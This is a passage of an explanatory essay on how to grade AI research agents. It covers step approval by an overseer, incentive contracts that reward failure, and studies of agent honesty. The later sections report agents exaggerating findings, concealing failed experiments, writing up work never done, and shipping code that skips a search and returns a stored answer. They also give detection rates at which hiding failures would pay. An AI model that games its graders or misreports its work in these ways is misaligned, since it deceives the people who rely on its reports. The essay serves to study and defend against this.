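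Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended above 0.5 and was recorded as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that either the agent reserved high probabilities for ideas that deserved them or it didn't test its favourites hard enough. A score for well-chosen tests should penalise weak testing, but the register alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Weaker models also kept the register badly. For example, GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open on average.

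### When the overseer is wrong

Grading a step before its result is known keeps luck and hindsight out of the grade, but it also prevents results from correcting the grader's mistakes. If an overseer wrongly thinks that checking server logs is a waste of time, that step earns a low mark, and no later success will raise it. Journals that review study plans have the same weakness, because when reviewers reject a plan that would have worked, the study may never happen and nobody learns that they were wrong. Rewards based on results are noisy, but they eventually give credit to a test that keeps exposing real faults, even if the developer thought it pointless.

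Model judges are prone to flagging correct steps as errors when they can't see how the run turned out. In a small experiment by Xia and colleagues, most judges did this less often once they could see the result. The result didn't change what the agent had known, but it helped a weak judge understand what the step was for.

The simplest way for developers to address this is to put more resources into the forecast, since training can wait for an answer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest prediction markets, tournaments or whole research projects, but warn that a stronger forecaster might approve a step because it foresees a high score, without mentioning that the score would come from cheating. Developers can also let the agent explain its reasons before the overseer decides. This helps with unusual ideas, but it also lets the agent try to talk the overseer into bad ones.

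A more promising reply is to use results to grade the overseer instead of the agent. Even when an investigation has no answer key, many of its individual tests have clear results. If an overseer assigned a probability of 0.4 to each of 50 possible causes before the agent tested them, about 20 should turn out to be real. A total of 5 or 40 would show that the forecasts were poor, and the credit for each test would stay the same. This fits Baron and Hershey's point that an evaluator can legitimately learn from outcomes about the odds in similar future cases. The developer would also have to run some of the tests the overseer rejected, because unjustified rejections would otherwise go unnoticed.

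Correcting the overseer in this way again gives results some influence over its approval. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the more approval depends on what the agent achieves, the higher the measured reward and the weaker the protection against cheating. Updating the overseer occasionally, from a large pool of past cases, should be safer than adjusting its approval after each attempt, but none of these experiments tests that.

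### The sign-up case by foresight

Suppose a competent overseer approves each step from the evidence the agent had gathered when it acted, without seeing what came next.

| Step | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans to test the tracking fault | Full | The likeliest cause, and the logs can settle it |
| 2. Guesses a column name, gets an error | Half | A sound purpose, but the agent could have read the column list |
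| 3. Reruns the query and rules the tracking fault out | Full | The right query, and a correct reading of the result |
| 4. Drops it, gives the reason, turns to price | Full | The likeliest cause remaining |
| 5. Misreads the date and blames the price rise | None | The record in front of the agent shows the true date |
| 6. Estimates the sign-ups lost to the price rise | None | Rests on the misreading |
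| 7. Finds the misreading and drops price | Full | Rechecks a claim on which everything depended |
| 8. Reports the phone form as likeliest | Half | An honest report, but the agent could have tested the form first |

Steps 1, 3 and 4 keep full credit even though the tracking fault was a dead end, and step 4 does so even though the price rise was also a dead end. Steps 1 and 3 would have earned the same credit if the logs had shown a tracking fault.

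Whether to approve step 6 depends on what "the evidence available" means. Estimating the damage from the price rise was sensible given what the agent believed, but not given the record it had opened. The record is the better standard, because a grader who used the agent's beliefs would approve work built on any mistake the agent hadn't noticed. The overseer has to read the record, though, because one who takes the agent's word for the date would approve steps 5 and 6.

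If a half counts as 0.5, the investigation averages 0.63. An agent that read the date correctly would average 0.83 over six steps. The agent that stopped after step 4 and named the price rise would average 0.80 over five steps if its report also earned a half. A developer who used these averages to choose between finished reports would still prefer the agent that stopped early to the one that made a mistake and corrected it.

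MONA never compares those averages during training. After step 4, the agent gets half credit if it reports at once and full credit if it checks the date of the price rise, so training pushes it towards checking.

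## Rewards for failure when effort and failures are hidden

An overseer can approve steps in advance only if it can see what the investigator is doing, and a funder often can't. It may pay a laboratory for two years, learn that the project failed, and not know whether the researchers tested a promising idea that proved false or hardly tried. Journals that offer Registered Reports avoid much of this problem because they review the plan and later check that the researchers followed it. A funder that sees only results has to set its payments so that making a serious attempt pays better than hardly trying.

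### A model of exploring, repeating and idling

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who, in each of two periods, can use a known method, try a new one or idle. The new method is at first less likely to succeed than the known one, but a single success makes it look better. A worker who explores tries the new method first, keeps it if it works and goes back to the known method if it fails. The funder sees only success or failure. It can promise a payment for each sequence of results but can't fine the worker.

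Suppose the known method works 80% of the time. The new method has a 75% chance of being sound. If it is sound it always works, and if not it never does. A period's work costs the researcher 1 with the known method and 1.5 with the new one. Idling costs nothing and always fails. Over two periods, exploring means trying the new method first and returning to the known one if it fails. This produces 2 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.7 successes on average, compared with 1.6 from using the known method twice. If a success is worth 100 to the funder, exploring is worth 10 more.

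The table compares three contracts. The first pays a flat rate per success. The other two come from Manso's formulas. The second is the cheapest contract that gets this researcher to explore without a payment for early failure, and the third is the cheapest that does so with one.

| | Flat rate per success | Pay for late success | Pay for late success and early failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period succeeds | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
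| First period fails | 0 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Second period succeeds after a failure | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Second period succeeds after a success | 1.25 | 7.50 | 6.25 |
| Researcher's gain from exploring | −0.75 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| Gain from using the known method twice | 0 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| Gain from idling, then using the known method | 0 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Funder's expected payment | 2.00 | 5.88 | 5.63 |

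Under the flat rate, the researcher is worse off exploring and sticks to the known method. The other two contracts make exploring at least as good for the researcher as any alternative, and a slightly larger payment for two successes would make it strictly best. Neither contract pays for a first success, because the known method is more likely to produce one. A second success is better evidence that the researcher found something new, so the funder waits for it before paying.

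The third contract pays for an early failure because failure is also evidence. An explorer fails in the first period 25% of the time and a researcher using the known method 20% of the time, a ratio of 1.25. An explorer succeeds twice 75% of the time, and the other researcher 64% of the time, a ratio of 1.17. An early failure is therefore the better sign of exploration, and paying for it saves the funder 0.25. In general, write p for the known method's chance of success, q for the new method's chance at first and r for its chance after one success. Paying for failure is the cheaper way to make the known method less tempting if

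(1 − q)/(1 − p) ≥ qr/p².

Manso calls exploration "radical" when this condition holds and "moderate" when it doesn't. It tends to hold when the known method is very reliable, because a reliable method seldom fails.

The table also shows the danger of paying for failure, since a researcher who idles in the first period always fails and so always collects the 2.75. Trying is worthwhile only because of the 6.25 for two successes, which an idler can't earn. If the funder couldn't commit to that later payment, paying for failure would mostly pay for idling. Manso shows that if the new method costs enough more than the known one, no series of one-period contracts can induce exploration. In this example, the limit is about 1.05 times the cost of the known method, and the new method costs 1.5 times as much as the known one.

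Paying for failure is also a mistake when the known method isn't tempting. In this example, if the new method cost less than about 1.2 times as much as the known one, the funder would only need to prevent idling, and paying for failure would make idling more attractive.

### What people do under these contracts

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the idea with a computer game in which each player ran a lemonade stand for 20 periods. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe and a price that worked well in the business district. The best strategy was to move to the school and sell a very different lemonade, but players who moved there had to substantially change at least two other choices to match the profit from the manager's strategy.

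The experimenters assigned players at random to one of three contracts. The first paid a fixed wage, the second paid half of all profits, and the third paid half of the profits from only the last ten periods. Under the third contract, early failure did not reduce a player's pay and late success raised it, but players earned nothing for failing.

| Contract | Players | Tried other locations, first ten periods | At the school in the last period | Average profit per period |
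|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% of choices | 60% | 102 francs |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | 96 francs |
| Half of late profits | 47 | 82% | over 80% | 111 francs |

Players on the third contract spent more time on their early decisions and kept more careful notes than players on the fixed wage, even though nothing they did in the first ten periods affected their pay. Standard theories of effort predict that they would idle during those periods.

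Participants might also have taken their contract as a hint about the best strategy. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 more people two of the contracts and had them roll a die to determine which one they got. Of those who got the late-profit contract, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of those who got a share of all profits.

Threatening to end the game early undid much of the benefit of the late-profit contract. When the contract added a rule that the game would stop after ten periods if profits had been too low, only 45% of the players whose game continued ended at the school. Paying 250 francs to players whose game ended early raised the figure to 65%. This reward for failure restored some of the exploration that the threat had discouraged.

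The lemonade game was built so that exploring was the right choice. A second experiment, in which 30 people prospected for gold, included cases where it wasn't. One mountain yielded 100 nuggets half the time. The other had a probability p of yielding 100 nuggets on every try, and otherwise it never yielded any. Trying the first mountain cost 0.25 nuggets, trying the second cost 0.75, and staying at home cost nothing. The late-profit contract paid 10% of the gold found in the second of two periods.

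Under that contract, a player who stays at home first and then tries the reliable mountain expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 = 4.75 nuggets. One who starts with the uncertain mountain expects

−0.75 + p × 9.25 + (1 − p) × 4.75,

which exceeds 4.75 only if p is above one in six. With p at 0.35, 24 of the 30 explored, compared with 9 when the contract paid 10% of the gold from both periods. With p at 0.05, only 2 explored and 17 stayed at home, while nobody stayed at home under the contract that paid for both periods. The employer's expected profit at p = 0.05 was 59 nuggets with the late-profit contract and 76 with the other. Tolerating failure therefore paid for idling when the new method was a long shot.

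A field comparison comes closer to real research because scientists choose their own projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and judges results over the long term, with scientists on standard US government grants. According to Manso's summary, this kind of funding motivates creativity.

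Selection makes the size of the effect uncertain. The institute chooses scientists it expects to do well, and its selectors may notice promise that past publications don't show. Scientists with unusual ideas may also be keener to apply. Comparing scientists with similar records removes only the differences that appear in those records. Ederer and Manso make a similar criticism of field studies in general, that the incentives people face may depend on who they are. Comparing scientists with similar records also can't separate the effect of tolerating failure from that of the longer horizon, since the same scientists get both.

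### Failures that never reach the report

A funder learns of a laboratory's failure when the laboratory reports it, but AI research agents often leave their failures out of their reports.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built 100 research tasks from scientific papers in seven fields. Each agent received the state of knowledge and an unresolved question, but not the published answer. Seventy tasks were open-ended, and the other 30 had a measurable target. Eight combinations of a language model and the software that runs it each attempted every task, for 800 runs averaging 92 steps each.

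Three experts read complete runs and sorted what went wrong into 45 kinds of failure. An AI judge then inspected the code, logs, data and report of every run, and had to support each finding with evidence such as a line of a log. On 50 runs that the experts had also labelled, the judge agreed with them on 92.1% of decisions about whether a run contained a given failure, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75.

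The judge found that in 78.1% of the runs, the agent exaggerated its findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts. In 60.8%, the agent acknowledged contradictory evidence during its analysis but ignored it in its conclusions. The most common failure, in 82.5% of runs, was submitting work without fixing a serious flaw the agent had identified in its final self-review.

In one run, an agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network that had barely learned anything. The agent called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its own review, but still opened the abstract with the claim that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have taken little work.

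The first figure counts both exaggeration and concealment, and Fei and colleagues don't report them separately, so the share of runs that hid a failed test may be lower. They also don't give the judge's accuracy for each kind of failure. Fixed limits on time and computation may have caused some of the failures. These uncertainties affect the exact percentages more than the general finding, since exaggerated or selective reporting was among the ten most common failures for all eight systems.

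Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark with stricter rules. They asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers and specify what a good one must contain. Nine agents attempted all 15 studies and submitted a paper, code and logs for each. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent wrote up work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. The task instructions had stated the integrity rules.

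A submission failed if it broke any one rule, so the 114 failures include both minor and serious cases. Three newer models did clearly better, and GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 studies. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have graded its own work leniently.

### Agents that report failures but don't change course

By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports two detailed case studies in which the agents' logs showed no attempt to hide failed experiments. The research questions came from two unpublished papers, whose authors supplied them. Each question went to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The same authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, and rejected both. The logs showed that the agents had started with ambitious claims and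 dropped them in favour of negative results.

Fei and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference doesn't come only from the model. The case-study agents had much more time, and their software prompted the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, which exposed five cases of invented or misreported results. The researchers also looked for different things in the two studies. An agent can report every experiment and still draw too broad a conclusion, which the judge for the 100 tasks would have counted as exaggeration.

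The case-study agents responded badly when ideas failed. One was designing a way to detect when a table of data no longer resembles a model's usual data. It tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible instead of trying a different kind of solution. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its method after five.

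Other AI models reviewed the work and repeatedly found that it wasn't good enough. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither started again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The task required a paper and gave no option to report that there was nothing to publish, which may have encouraged a weak negative result. A third run, with a different model and software, repeated most of the failures on one of the questions.

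These two papers would do well under a rule that rewards every disclosed dead end. But the agents rejected their early ideas using small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, so the refutations established little. In the sign-up case, this is like ruling out the tracking fault after comparing five minutes of records. Kirgis and colleagues used only two research questions, and their reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

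*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested the failure to change course under tighter control. Agents had up to eight actions to answer each question by searching a small collection of paragraphs, and the researchers could make the search tool return irrelevant text. Every model whose judgements they recorded judged the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions, and otherwise mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions.

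Stopping would have helped Claude Haiku 4.5, which reached that point on 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer from what it knew, it got 114 right. Without being forced, it answered only one. Sin and colleagues' game-playing agents had the opposite fault and answered before they had enough evidence.

Telling the agents about the limit mostly changed when they stopped. Small models that knew the limit waited until the eighth action to stop, and until the sixteenth when the researchers doubled the limit. Writing a stopping rule into the instructions only partly worked. Software worked for every model by leaving "answer" as the only available action after the agent had judged five results useless.

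The study is relevant to credit for honest self-assessment. An agent could earn a point for correctly labeling each failed search without ever acting on the labels. A grader should give credit for the first few searches, which were reasonable attempts to find out whether the tool worked, and less for each one after that.

### Reading the report or reading the log

A grader who reads only the final report has to guess which tests the agent ran. Suppose four agents investigate the fall in sign-ups and all name the phone form as the most likely cause, but they differ in what they did about the tracking fault.

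| What the agent did | What its report states | Grade from the report | Grade from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the server logs | The logs rule out a tracking fault | Credit | Credit |
| Checked the server logs | Nothing about tracking | No credit, since the leading cause seems untested | Credit for the test, a deduction for leaving it out |
| Never checked | The logs rule out a tracking fault | Credit | No credit, and a deduction for the false claim |
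| Never checked | Nobody has tested for a tracking fault | No credit | No credit for a test, and no deduction |

The first and third agents' reports look identical. The third kind of agent was common in Fei and colleagues' sample: in 72.1% of runs, the judge found a mismatch between the method an agent described and the code it had written.

Leaving out failures can also make a positive finding look stronger than it is. Suppose an agent compares sign-ups in 20 groups of customers, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing an unusual fall by accident. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the report mentions only the group that stood out, the reader will think the chance of a false alarm was just 5%. Reporting the other 19 comparisons would give the reader reason to be sceptical.

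The log solves both problems if someone can read it. A judge that read the transcript once found 63.5% of expert-labelled failures, while one given the files and a detailed procedure found 80.7%. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the files from that of the procedure. The extra work needn't take prohibitively long. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, grading the papers, code and logs took about 63 hours, while the agents took 1,943 hours to produce them.

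Even a complete set of files can mislead a grader who doesn't check what ran. One agent in Fei and colleagues' sample had to search for the best setting of an error-correction method for quantum computers. It submitted a program with a working search, but by default the program skipped the search and returned an answer stored in advance, as its comments explained. Reading the report or skimming the code would suggest that the search had run, and only a record of what the program executed would show that it hadn't.

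Manso notes that if a funder has some evidence of the worker's actions, the best contract uses both that evidence and the results, and relies more on the evidence as it becomes more precise. The funder can stop paying for results only if it observes the actions perfectly. An agent's log is far more precise than anything a funder usually knows about a laboratory, so a grader who reads the log has much less need to treat failure as a sign of effort. But as long as judges miss about a fifth of failures, results should keep some weight.

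### Paying agents to disclose failures

A developer could also reward agents for reporting dead ends, which would help people who read only the report. The simplest way is to add a fixed bonus for each disclosed failure, and an agent could collect it in several ways.

An AI agent rewarded for failures could invent them. If it writes "I checked the server logs and found nothing" without checking, it is like the idle researcher who collects 2.75. The developer can prevent this by rewarding only failures that match an entry in a log that the software, not the agent, writes.

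The agent could also run real tests of very unlikely explanations. Scaling the bonus to the information gained removes most of that incentive. Ruling out a cause that had a probability of 0.01 is worth log₂(1/0.99), or 0.014 bits, so the agent would need about 50 such tests to match the 0.74 bits from ruling out the tracking fault. The judge must set the probabilities, because the agent could overstate its own.

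A bonus for listing weaknesses would encourage the case-study agents' habit of adding caveats until the main point was hard to find. One reviewer described the result as "dense and heavily hedged". An agent can also disclose a problem without acting on it, like the one that called its finding uninterpretable and still put it first. A better rule gives credit for a disclosed failure only if the conclusion takes account of it. In the shop example, an agent that reports the true date of the price rise but still blames the price would earn nothing for the disclosure. One line stating what the agent tested and why it dropped the idea would be enough, and that line can also help the agent while it is still working.

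Instead of paying for disclosure, a developer can make concealment unprofitable. Suppose hiding a failure raises the score by g if nobody notices and lowers it by f if the judge finds out, which happens with probability d. Hiding the failure pays on average when

(1 − d) × g > d × f.

To make hiding failures unprofitable, the penalty f must be more than 0.24 times g if the judge finds 80.7% of hidden failures, and more than 0.57 times g if it finds 63.5%. Both detection rates come from Fei and colleagues and cover all 45 kinds of failure, so the rate for concealment alone could be quite different.

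Heavy penalties have a drawback, because judges also accuse honest agents. About one in seven of the failures the better judge reported was one the experts hadn't found. An agent that runs many tests gives a judge more chances to claim it left something out, so a large penalty could make thorough investigation risky, much as the threat of an early end discouraged the lemonade sellers. Reducing g is safer, because an agent gains nothing from hiding a sound failed test if disclosing it never lowers the report's score.

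Fei and colleagues doubt that another score would solve the problem, since agents could game it too. They recommend a check, outside the agent's control, of whether the method supports the conclusion, but they didn't test one. For example, software could reject a report if its headline relies on a result that the agent called uninterpretable in its own review.

No such check can find a hypothesis that the agent never considered. If the shop's agent never thinks of the sign-up form, the form will appear in neither its report nor its log, and every test it ran may still be sound. The grader can notice the gap only if it has its own list of possible causes.
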